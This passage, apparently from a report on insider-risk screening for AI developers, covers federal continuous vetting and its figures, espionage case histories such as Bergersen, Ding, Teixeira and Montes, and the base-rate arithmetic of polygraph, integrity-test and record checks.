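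One source of criminal records is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps the fingerprints an authorized agency submits for a person. If police later arrest that person and send in matching fingerprints, the FBI notifies the agency. The service misses arrests abroad and arrests where police take no fingerprints. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) lists March 2026 as the milestone for starting to enroll contractors' staff.

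A federal statute, 5 U.S.C. 9101, covers agencies' access to criminal-history records for national security checks. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* notes that an agency needs the person's written consent and may use the records only for authorized purposes. The same article reports that an audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found some airport workers missing from the FBI's continuous monitoring. The monitoring can't reveal a person's arrest unless someone has enrolled that person correctly.

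Periodic reinvestigations have almost ended. Agencies scheduled 7,716 in January to March 2025 and 73 in April to June 2026, and DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June, with a few exceptions. Contractor employees instead submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026). Executive Order 12968 still requires periodic reinvestigation, but according to Jones, a 2020 issuance from the two offices that set vetting policy treats enrollment in a suitable continuous vetting program as compliance.

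A Top Secret reinvestigation usually included a new interview, in which an investigator could follow up an odd answer. Continuous vetting may lose some of that, because it brings in an investigator mainly when something in a record needs explaining. The five-year questionnaire still gives the government new answers to compare with the records. The new system is plainly better at catching a drunk-driving charge, but it is much harder to say whether it is better at catching a relationship with a foreign officer that has left no record.

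### One alert, from arrival to decision

DCSA (2022) lists four steps for handling an alert: the alert itself, assessment, investigation and determination. Suppose police arrest a cleared engineer for fraud on a Saturday.

1. The arrest fingerprints match the set the FBI has kept, and DCSA receives an alert.
2. DCSA staff assess whether the record really belongs to the engineer and is serious enough to pursue. They would also want to know whether the engineer or the employer has already reported it.
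3. Investigators obtain the police and court papers and ask the engineer for an explanation. This can take a while, as DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people its alerts concern.
4. Adjudicators uphold, suspend or revoke the engineer's eligibility. DCSA may also work with the person to deal with the problem, which makes more sense for debt than for fraud.

If the clearance is suspended or revoked, the employer must cut off access to classified information wherever the engineer works, debrief the engineer, correct the clearance record and change any lock combinations the engineer knew, according to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, on the same blog as Jones's article. If the engineer works at a government site, the employer must also notify the customer. This list is fuller than anything in 3.9.2e, and a private company could adopt most of it now.

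Continuous vetting can reveal a problem years before the next reinvestigation. In Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, Lietzau described an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder, issued over an incident the day before. DCSA coordinated with the police, who arrested the person. The next reinvestigation was five and a half years away. Such examples come from the agency that runs the program, which picks its best ones, so they don't show the average time gained.

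### What the figures count

DCSA reports that it continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in fiscal year 2025. The Performance Accountability Council puts coverage at 78% of the vetted workforce in April to June 2026, up from 72% three quarters earlier. Most of the people not covered hold less sensitive jobs, since the national security workforce is already enrolled. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 of those enrolled, or roughly a quarter, work for contractors.

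*Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz, 2026), reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 in April to June 2025. Jones estimates, from measuring the bars of an unlabeled official chart, that new alerts peaked near 125,000 in the following quarter and then fell to about 50,000. The council has not explained the fall.

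Jones cites the council's rate of about 1.13 new alerts per 100 people enrolled for October to December 2025. At that rate, a company with 200 people in a similar program would get about nine alerts a year, which one security officer could handle. But the rate may be different at a private employer, which cannot check the same records and whose staff may differ from the federal workforce.

The share of alerts that turn out to matter is harder to find. The Homeland Security Department told an advisory committee in September 2026 that it had handled more than 500,000 alerts in the last quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2% high, which would be about 10,000 high-risk alerts in three months. But this one department's total is about five times the council's count as Czyz gives it, so the two figures presumably cover different things. Homeland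 Security may be including every match before anyone has sorted them.

The council's quarterly metrics separate new alerts from those somebody had already reported, but they omit the most useful numbers, which are how many alerts proved valid and how many led to a suspension or revocation. Without them, nobody outside the government can calculate what share of alerts justified taking away access.

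The alerts count recorded events such as arrests, bad debts and unreported trips, and none of these published series shows how many led to a recruited insider. Some recruits may even look better in the data after they are recruited. An engineer who pays off overdue loans with a foreign service's money will have a better credit record, provided the payments are small enough to attract no other attention. The rise in alerts is good evidence that DCSA now learns of recorded misconduct sooner and more often, but it is very weak evidence about espionage. Cleared people have gone on to spy and leak under every version of the system.

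### Delays, backlogs and unreliable data

Czyz told the subcommittee that an initial Top Secret clearance took an average of 206 days in January to March 2025, against a goal of 114. For the same quarter of 2026, the council's chart shows 148 days for high-risk cases, the tier that includes Top Secret. That is an improvement, but the target is now 75 days.

Both averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, a convention that Congress set in 2004. In spring 2026 the council began reporting on all cases, which raised the high-risk average for the investigation phase from 67 days to 82. GAO's 2025 audit found that 86% of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate, mostly because of a faulty calculation method, and that much of what the government reported from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

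Delay now affects rescreening too. Between April and June 2026, the number of alerts awaiting a fuller investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000. Contractors have told the government that unresolved alerts keep some employees from moving to new positions or programs, so an employee can be held back before anyone decides whether the alert matters. A private company would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it restricted people faster than it could investigate them.

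Old software is part of the trouble. The Defense Department began building a new vetting system in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It spent $2.4 billion on the new system and its predecessors through fiscal year 2024, and it projects another $2.2 billion through 2031. A third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. The council itself rates the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", one step above the lowest grade. In July 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, had implemented one of GAO's 14 priority recommendations, not all of which concern vetting.

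DCSA is also trying to speed up its work with AI, which it says is taking background checks from "months to hours." An agency official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

Faster information helps only if somebody acts on it. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, September 2026) covers an inspector general's findings about the Homeland Security Department. The department disputed the findings, saying it was wrong to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. GAO expects to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in fall 2026, which may include more detail on what happens after an alert.

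### Clearances and SP 800-172 side by side

The table compares a contractor employee's clearance with the two personnel requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. It covers the case where the agency has not used the contract to extend its own vetting to the firm's staff.

| | Security clearance | SP 800-172 (3.9.1e and 3.9.2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Executive orders, government directives and 32 CFR Part 117 | A contract, or the firm's own choice |
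| Data available | Sworn-off privacy releases, interviews, criminal, credit, travel and terrorism records | Whatever an ordinary employer may lawfully collect |
| Penalty for lying | Loss of the clearance, and up to five years in prison | Loss of the job or offer, if the firm so decides |
| Who decides | Government adjudicators | The firm |
| Appeal rights | Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal board | None in the standard |
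| Cost | The government pays for the investigation, and the firm for its security staff and paperwork | The firm pays, unless the contract price covers it |
| Speed | 148 days on average for initial high-risk cases in early 2026, without the slowest tenth; some alerts arrive within a day | Set by the firm or the contract, with no deadline for responding to adverse information |

A developer could copy several of the cheaper features of government clearances. It could require staff with access to model weights to declare foreign income and approaches from strangers, give written reasons when it restricts someone, and have a second manager hear appeals. None of this needs government data. But the developer could enforce its rules only by threatening dismissal, which may not worry an engineer whom a foreign service is paying well.

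Collecting as much personal information as the government does would be riskier. In 2015 two intrusions at the Office of Personnel Management compromised vetting files on more than 22 million people. A developer that kept records of its engineers' debts, relatives abroad and past mistakes would create a smaller version of the same target, and a foreign intelligence service that stole those records could use them to choose whom to approach.

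## What espionage cases show about warning signs before and after hiring

Espionage cases can show what an employer could have found out about people who spied, and when. Figures on continuous vetting, by contrast, cover the arrests, debts and trips found among everyone who holds a clearance.

### The collected cases

The Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who spied. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 people, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extends the count to 209 and the period to 2015.

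Everyone in the database is a US citizen. Most were convicted of espionage or a related crime, but the database also includes people who defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors, provided there was clear evidence against them. The researchers worked mainly from press reports, court papers and books. The table groups Herbig's figures by when each person began spying, and its clearance row adds up the figures for clearance levels that Herbig lists separately.

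| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 |
| Recruited by family or friends | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Were 40 or older when they began | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Had money among their motives | 41 | 58 | 37 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |

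Volunteers outnumber recruits by 120 to 87, with two people unclassified. Foreign services directly recruited only 57 people, a little over a quarter of the total, and a relative or friend brought in each of the other 30 recruits. A company that tells its staff to report approaches from foreign strangers is therefore preparing for a minority of the known cases. According to The Washington Times (2008), only two of the 11 most recent spies in Herbig's earlier study were recruits, but Herbig warned that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

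About two thirds of the 209 held a clearance when they began spying, so the government had already investigated and approved them. This is limited evidence against clearances, because cleared people have access to most of the secrets and nobody knows how many would-be spies the process turned away. The share without a clearance rose from 18% of those who began before 1980 to 43% of those who began after 1989.

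Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 had an accomplice with access and 16 passed unclassified information. Another 12 sold what they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. Cutting off access would not have stopped these 12, because they had already lost it. An AI engineer could similarly remember how a company trained its model, though not the model's weights.

Most American spies seem to have decided to spy only after they had access, sometimes long after. Half of those who began spying after 1989 were at least 40. But some clearly decided earlier. James Clark had been spying for East Germany for about ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He lied about his long involvement in Communist groups and got the clearance. Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, discussed below, agreed to work for Cuba before they took the government jobs that made them useful. A check at hiring could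 in principle stop people like these.

### Motives and warning signs

Money is the most common motive in all three periods. Herbig puts it at 28% since 1990, but that is a share of all the motives recorded, and many people had several. Of the 67 people in that period, 37 (55%) had money among their motives, 45% had divided loyalties, 33% wanted to please someone, 30% were disgruntled and 27% wanted recognition.

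A foreign government can coerce an engineer by threatening their parents, but coercion is rare in the known American cases. It was a motive for only two of the 67, and for 11 of all 209. Divided loyalties are far more common, though a list of relatives abroad is a poor way to find them.

Unexplained wealth, which seemed one of the better warning signs in the clearance guidelines, is also absent in many cases. Among people who began spying after 1989, 68% received no payment. Some were caught before they could pass anything, and others spied from conviction. Over the whole period, Herbig found reports that 44 people (21%) had shown unexplained affluence while spying.

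Debt is more common. A third of the 209 reportedly had trouble with it before they began spying. Herbig also counts 19 people who had separated or divorced in the previous six months, and 29 whose behavior changed radically before or during the spying. Typically, she writes, a personal problem grows over some months until a smaller event, such as another lawyer's bill in a divorce, pushes the person to act.

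These percentages could be too low or too high. If no journalist mentioned a spy's debts, the database has no record of them, so the true figure may be higher. But reporters look for debts after an arrest, and colleagues remember odd remarks they would otherwise have forgotten.

The more serious problem is that the database has no comparison group of honest colleagues. If a third of spies had money trouble and a third of their loyal coworkers did too, knowing who had money trouble would not help an employer identify the spies. An employer can learn from the figures which signs were present in known cases, but not how suspicious to be of an employee who shows one of them.

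Herbig's data also include only people whose spying came to light, which affects one of her more hopeful findings. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest, which she calls heartening for counterespionage. Detection may well have improved, but the latest group is bound to be short of long careers because the count ends in 2015. Anyone who began in 2010 and escapes notice until 2030, for example, is missing from it. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, was arrested in 2008, 23 years after he stopped passing documents to Israel.

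### Employees with nothing to find at hiring

Gregg Bergersen is close to a textbook example of a recruited insider. He was a Navy veteran with a Top Secret clearance who analyzed weapons sales at the Pentagon. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer from Louisiana who was supplying information to a Chinese intelligence contact. Bergersen was thinking about retirement, and Kuo offered him a future in a defense consulting firm. Kuo also took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling. Kuo told him the information was for Taiwan, and Bergersen believed him.

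A check at hiring could not have found a relationship that began in 2006. The paid trips and cash that followed were the kind of adverse information an employer would want, but in Herbig's account no colleague reports them. The FBI found Bergersen through its investigation of Chi Mak, an engineer at a defense company in California. Agents searched Mak's home and saw Kuo's name in an address book, then followed Kuo and filmed him putting money in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen pleaded guilty in 2008 and received 57 months in prison. The FBI began to investigate another of Kuo's sources, James Fondren, because agents happened to arrest Kuo at Fondren's house.

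Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large AI models. While still at Google, he became involved with a Chinese company that offered to make him chief technology officer. He founded his own company in China in 2023 and also applied for a Chinese government talent program.

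Ding began copying material about three years after Google hired him in 2019, so there was probably nothing to find when he was hired. By 2023 the warning signs were two outside roles, the talent application and a year of uploads. According to the indictment, Google asked Ding about a further upload in early December 2023 and accepted his written assurance that he had deleted the material. Google cut off his access at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

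The jury and the judge disagreed about whether this was espionage. The jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August 2026 the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts. He found that the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*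 (2026).

Ding should therefore not count as a proven state recruit. That distinction matters less to an employer than to a prosecutor, because Google did not need to know who would benefit before acting on his undeclared second job and his copying of confidential files.

People working for Saudi Arabia approached two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, when both already had legitimate jobs at the company. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships, received a luxury watch and large payments through an account abroad. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up the data of more than 6,000 users, although his work of keeping the site running gave him no reason to. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and put him on leave in December 2015. A US jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, but Alzabarah has never stood trial.

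At both companies, the best evidence was in the access records for months before anyone acted on it. In a 2006 comparison of spies and computer saboteurs, which Herbig summarizes, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute also found that many insiders did things on computers that could have alerted the organization. Such evidence is more useful than an employee's debts because honest engineers are much less likely to look up thousands of strangers' accounts than to owe money.

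### Employees who hid something at hiring

Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for about 30 years. A Cuban intelligence official recruited them and told Kendall to look for a job in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He had been teaching at the State Department on contract, and in 1985 he moved into a position there that came with a Secret clearance. He later held a Top Secret clearance.

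A thorough check might have found that the couple had grown marijuana in their basement and traveled illegally to Cuba before 1985. Neither fact would have proved that they were agents, but the travel was at least a link to the country they spied for. The FBI began looking for a spy at the State Department in 2006, and an undercover agent posing as a Cuban officer got the couple to talk about their work. They pleaded guilty in 2009, and Kendall received a life sentence.

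False applications are not especially rare among known spies. According to The Washington Times, nine of the 11 recent cases in Herbig's earlier study involved people with clearances, and three of those nine had hidden parts of their past, invented an identity or used false documents. Better verification would have had a real chance of catching those three, but would have been less likely to catch someone whose only secret was a conversation with a foreign officer.

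The most common recent cases at technology companies involve North Korean remote workers who apply for jobs under the names of real Americans. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them connected. In 2024 the security-training firm KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the stolen identity belonged to a real person with a clean record. The company's security software detected malware on the new employee's computer soon after it arrived, and staff isolated the machine that evening.

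The background check confirmed that a person of that name had a good record, but it did not confirm that the applicant was that person. Meeting new staff face to face and comparing them with their documents would stop many of these applicants, and it requires no government data. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Identity checks can help against planted insiders like these, but they would not have stopped Bergersen, who was who he claimed to be.

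### Warnings that colleagues kept to themselves

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified documents without a foreign recruiter. In 2022 and 2023 he shared them with an online chat group, apparently to impress its members. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons. The Air Force's inspector general found that the clearance process had identified possible concerns about him, but that his unit never learned of them.

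The unit also had warnings. In September 2022 colleagues saw Teixeira taking notes from classified material, and supervisors told him to stop. In October they told him to stop searching through intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. Early in 2023 a supervisor saw him doing it again. Some of those who knew kept the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. Teixeira kept his access until April 2023, when the FBI arrested him after the documents had spread across the internet. He pleaded guilty and, in November 2024, was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

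The information was held in two places, and the people who could have combined it received neither half. A supervisor who saw only one odd search might reasonably have treated it as curiosity, but one who also knew about the school incident and the earlier warnings would probably have called security.

Many people are reluctant to report colleagues. Herbig describes a 1994 national poll in which respondents split evenly between those who would report a coworker's security violation at once and those who would first advise the person to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behavior that was serious and clearly related to security. PERSEREC researchers then drew up a short list of such behaviors, such as keeping classified material at home or having contact with someone linked to a foreign intelligence service. Focus group answers are only modest evidence of what people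 will do, but they suggest that a company would do better to ask for reports of a few specific acts than for general reports about colleagues who drink, divorce or seem unhappy.

Self-reporting also depends on the honesty of the person reporting. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command, began an affair with a Chinese graduate student he met in 2011 and gave her classified information. His clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name, which disclosed the contact but concealed the affair. Bishop was sentenced to 87 months in prison in 2014.

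### Warnings that reached someone in charge

Ana Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba while spying for Cuba. A fellow graduate student, Marta Velazquez, had recruited her in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 the two traveled to Cuba for training, changing passports in Madrid and Prague to hide the trip. The Cubans also had them practice for polygraphs. Screeners at hiring would have had to uncover a trip that an intelligence service had carefully concealed.

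In 1996, a colleague told a security official that he suspected Montes of being under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. Four years later, he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, remembered the interview and contacted the bureau. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, earlier than it had intended, because it feared she would pass on plans for the response to the September 11 attacks. She pleaded guilty, was sentenced to 25 years and left prison in January 2023.

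In 1996 the official had only a colleague's suspicion and Montes's denial to go on, and he must have handled other suspicions that came to nothing, so the case for doing more was weaker then than it looks now. An audit of her files might not have exposed her, because she memorized documents at work and typed them up at home. AI developers have an advantage because a thief has to copy model weights, which leaves a record in the logs that reviewers can find later.

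The case of Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin in the 1980s, is much harder to excuse. He told his supervisors that he was unhappy, did not want the job and should lose his clearance. He would have been difficult to replace, so they sent him to counseling and let him keep his access. He began crossing into East Berlin and passed classified information to East German intelligence for years. By his own account, people twice walked in on him photographing documents, apologized and left.

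Reports from colleagues do sometimes expose a spy. At a naval air station in the Philippines, colleagues of Michael Allen, a civilian clerk, noticed that he photocopied too much, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. They told Navy investigators, who filmed him hiding classified papers in his clothes. He was sentenced to eight years in prison. Carney's colleagues probably saw just as much, since he photographed documents in front of them, but Allen's colleagues put several observations together and took them to investigators.

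### What an adverse-information rule would repair

Requirement 3.9.2e, the rule on adverse information, would have made a difference in some of these cases and none in others.

| Point of failure | Cases | What the rule could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to find at hiring | Bergersen, Ding, the Twitter employees | Nothing at that stage, and later only if someone was checking outside work or access records |
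| Something to find, but the check missed it | Clark, Myers, the North Korean workers | Very little, since these cases needed a better check |
| Known, but not shared | Teixeira, the people who walked in on Carney | Little, unless the firm also requires reports and says who receives them |
| Shared, but not acted on or not acted on enough | Carney's supervisors, Montes in 1996, Ding in December 2023 | The most, because someone in charge already had the information |

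Teixeira's case could belong in either of the last two rows. His supervisors knew, so arguably the organization had obtained the information and had to act on it. A firm can remove the doubt with a written rule that anything a manager learns counts as known to the firm, and that the manager must report it to security the same day.

The rule fits Ding's case well. After Google found a suspicious upload, it could have restricted his access and reviewed his earlier activity while it checked his story. The review would probably have revealed the previous year's uploads, though by then those files had already left the company.

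A firm can also stop a spy without knowing that it has one. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to the Soviet Union in 1988. When investigators reviewed his clearance in 1990, they noticed his debts and revoked his access, and he left the Army the next year. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. The debts were weak evidence of spying, but they were enough to justify revoking his access, which ended his supply of new secrets. The same decision harms people who lose access over debts and are not spies, and the cases cannot show how many such people there were.

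An upcoming check can push an employee in financial trouble toward espionage. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, had a failed marriage and debts he could not pay. In 1984 his five-year reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his clearance and then his job. He decided to sell documents on stealth aircraft to the Soviet Union, but the FBI intercepted him before he could pass anything. A company that rescreens its staff should probably tell them beforehand that anyone who discloses money trouble will be helped, and perhaps have their access temporarily limited, rather than be dismissed.

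## How well screening can work: base rates and measurement studies

To judge a check, a company needs to know how often it would flag honest employees, which the company cannot learn from the espionage cases. It also needs a rough estimate of how many recruited insiders it has, because if there are very few, most of the people flagged by even a good check will be innocent.

### The arithmetic of a rare problem

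An AI developer might have 1,000 people with access to its model weights, 2 of whom have been secretly recruited by a foreign state. A check that flags half of recruited insiders and 5% of everyone else would flag 1 of the 2 insiders and about 50 of the other 998 people. Only about 2% of the people flagged would be recruited insiders, even though the check is ten times as likely to flag a recruited insider as anyone else.

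The reason is that the base rate, the share of people in the group who have the trait the test looks for, is only 0.2%. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of recruited insiders the check flags and *f* the share of honest people it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Recruits flagged per 1,000 people | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
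|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The check flags every recruit | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 recruits instead of 2 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 1 recruit in every 10,000 people | 0.05 | 50 | 0.1% |
| A second, independent check of everyone flagged | 0.5 | 2.5 | 17% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate would help most. Better detection can at most double the share of correct flags, because there are only two recruits to catch, while the false-alarm rate can fall a long way. A higher base rate also helps, but a company can raise it only by limiting screening to the people a foreign state is most likely to approach.

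In the table, adding a second check helps a lot, though it misses half of the recruited insiders that the first one caught. The improvement depends on the two checks' errors being unrelated, but an engineer who visits her parents abroad might fail both a travel check and a foreign-contacts check for the same innocent reason.

Passing the check is not very informative either. About 949 people pass, and one of them is a recruit, so passing lowers the chance that an engineer is a recruit from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 950.

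The rate of 2 in 1,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the real rate. The 67 known American spies who began between 1990 and 2015 average fewer than three a year, in a country where millions hold clearances. The government's rate is therefore probably far below 2 in 1,000, even if most spies escape notice. An AI developer's rate could be higher, because a small group of its employees may have access to something that several states want. But at a firm with 200 people with such access and the same rates as in the example, a round of checks would have about an 82% chance of flagging no recruits, and it would flag about ten honest people.

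### What happens after a flag

A check whose flags are wrong 98% of the time can still be useful, depending on what the developer does with a flag. If the developer quietly reviews each flagged person's access logs, and each review takes four hours, then 51 flags take 204 hours, or about five weeks of one analyst's time, and the 50 honest engineers need never know. If it dismisses everyone flagged, it loses 5% of the people with access and removes only one of the two recruits.

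The developer can limit the 51 flagged people's ability to copy weights while it reviews their logs, and dismiss only someone whose logs show a serious problem. This gives most of the protection of dismissing all 51 for much less harm, provided that the review uses new evidence and doesn't just repeat the original check. Dismissing everyone could still be better than doing nothing, because stolen weights could be worth billions. When 2% of flags are right, an action is worthwhile if the loss it prevents in the one true case is more than about 50 times the harm it does to each innocent person, and a billion-dollar theft would easily pass that test.

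*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) studies a similar choice with a mathematical model of a company that plants decoy files and watches who opens them. It finds that the best amount of evidence to require depends on how harmful a missed insider is compared with a false accusation. Requiring more evidence reduces false accusations if nothing else changes, but that advantage can disappear once the company adjusts the number of decoys and the length of monitoring to catch the same share of malicious insiders. A developer should therefore set its evidence threshold together with the rest of its monitoring.

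Employers have acted on weak evidence before. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 American workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing polygraph tests. Congress later banned most private employers from using the tests.

### How often to check

A check every *T* years finds a randomly timed event, such as an arrest, after *T*/2 years on average. That is 2.5 years for a five-year check and six months for an annual one, while continuous checking takes days. These figures assume that a check never misses the event. If each check detects it with probability *p*, the average delay rises to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). At *p* = 0.5, the average delay for a five-year check is 7.5 years, by which time the engineer may well have left.

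For model weights, it matters more whether the check comes before the theft. Suppose an engineer takes an undeclared payment from a foreign company and copies the weights 60 days later. A five-year check has about a 3% chance of falling within those 60 days, and an annual check about 16%. A continuous check would almost always come in time if the payment appeared in a record it searches. If the recruitment leaves no record, *p* is zero and checking more often does not help.

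Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. An honest engineer with a 5% chance of being flagged at each annual check has about a 23% chance of being flagged at least once in five years, if the errors are independent. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each would be affected more. If the developer checked 1,000 people every working day, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per person per day to keep false alarms to 50 a year.

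### Tests of honesty

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is probably the most useful scientific review of a test for spies. A polygraph records physiological reactions, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. The review committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Only four also included the kind of general questions that employers ask in screening.

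In 52 sets of laboratory data on polygraph tests, the National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86. The index is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is well above chance, but the committee thought real-world accuracy was almost certainly lower. Participants in mock crimes had little to lose and no training in countermeasures, such as deliberately changing their physical reactions. A foreign intelligence service could teach a recruit these techniques.

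The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and generously assumed that the test had an accuracy index of 0.90. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail, so 0.5% of the people who fail are spies. If they set it to reduce false alarms, only 2 spies and 39 loyal employees fail, so about 5% of the people who fail are spies, but the other 8 spies pass. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

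The committee advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors who screen for a disease with an imperfect test can usually follow it with a more accurate one, but the committee knew of no more accurate test to follow the polygraph. An AI developer may be better able to follow up, because its logs of who copied the weights are a separate source of evidence.

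The Energy Department later reduced the number of employees subject to its polygraph program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people should produce about a tenth as many false alarms. Whether it also misses more spies depends on how well the department chose which positions to keep testing.

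Integrity tests are questionnaires about a person's honesty, attitudes to rules and related traits. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 results covering 576,460 data points in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also found that the tests predicted misconduct. But in a report of the same work, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, they wrote that the tests predicted disruptive behavior in general better than theft alone, and espionage is an even narrower category than theft.

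A later analysis of 104 studies, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012), was much less favorable. It found that test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that employees reported themselves, but only 0.15 with misconduct in the employer's records and 0.11 with misconduct that other people reported. This gap is a serious problem for security screening, because someone who is frank about breaking rules will be frank on both the integrity test and the misconduct questionnaire, while a recruited insider has every reason to lie on both. Studies by the tests' publishers also gave a higher correlation with job performance (0.27) than studies by others (0.12).

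Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the new analysis used only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 analysis met their inclusion criteria. The dispute may not matter much for screening against spies. If scores and misconduct both follow a bell curve, and the 2 recruits are the worst 0.2% of employees for misconduct, then flagging the worst-scoring 5% would catch each recruit about 12% of the time using a test with a correlation of 0.15, and about 37% of the time using one with a correlation of 0.42. Both figures are worse than those for the invented check at the start, and they rest on the generous assumption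 that state recruits are simply extreme cases of ordinary misconduct.

### Records of past conduct

Employers check criminal records far more often than they use polygraphs, but the evidence on record checks is mixed. In *Criminal background and job performance* (2018), Minor, Persico and Weiss followed 10,699 sales and customer-service workers, mostly in call centers, from 2008 to 2014. About 11% had a criminal record, and employers dismissed 4.5% of the whole group for misconduct, which could be as minor as swearing or repeated absence. In sales, people with a record were about 34% more likely to be dismissed for misconduct. In customer service, the difference was smaller and only borderline significant.

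If a criminal record raised the risk of recruitment by the same 34%, an engineer with a record would have about a 2.7 in 1,000 chance of being a recruited insider, compared with 2 in 1,000 for one without. That difference is too small to justify treating the two very differently. Minor and colleagues also found no significant difference in misconduct between workers whose employers had information on criminal records at hiring and workers whose employers did not.

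Military data point in a similar direction. In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, Lundquist, Pager and Strader studied 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009, some with waivers for felony records. According to UMass Amherst's *Ex-Felons in the Military Are Promoted Faster*, the military discharged 6.6% of the felony group for a legal offense, compared with 5% of the others. Those with felony waivers were also 32% more likely to reach the rank of sergeant than similar recruits with no felony history.

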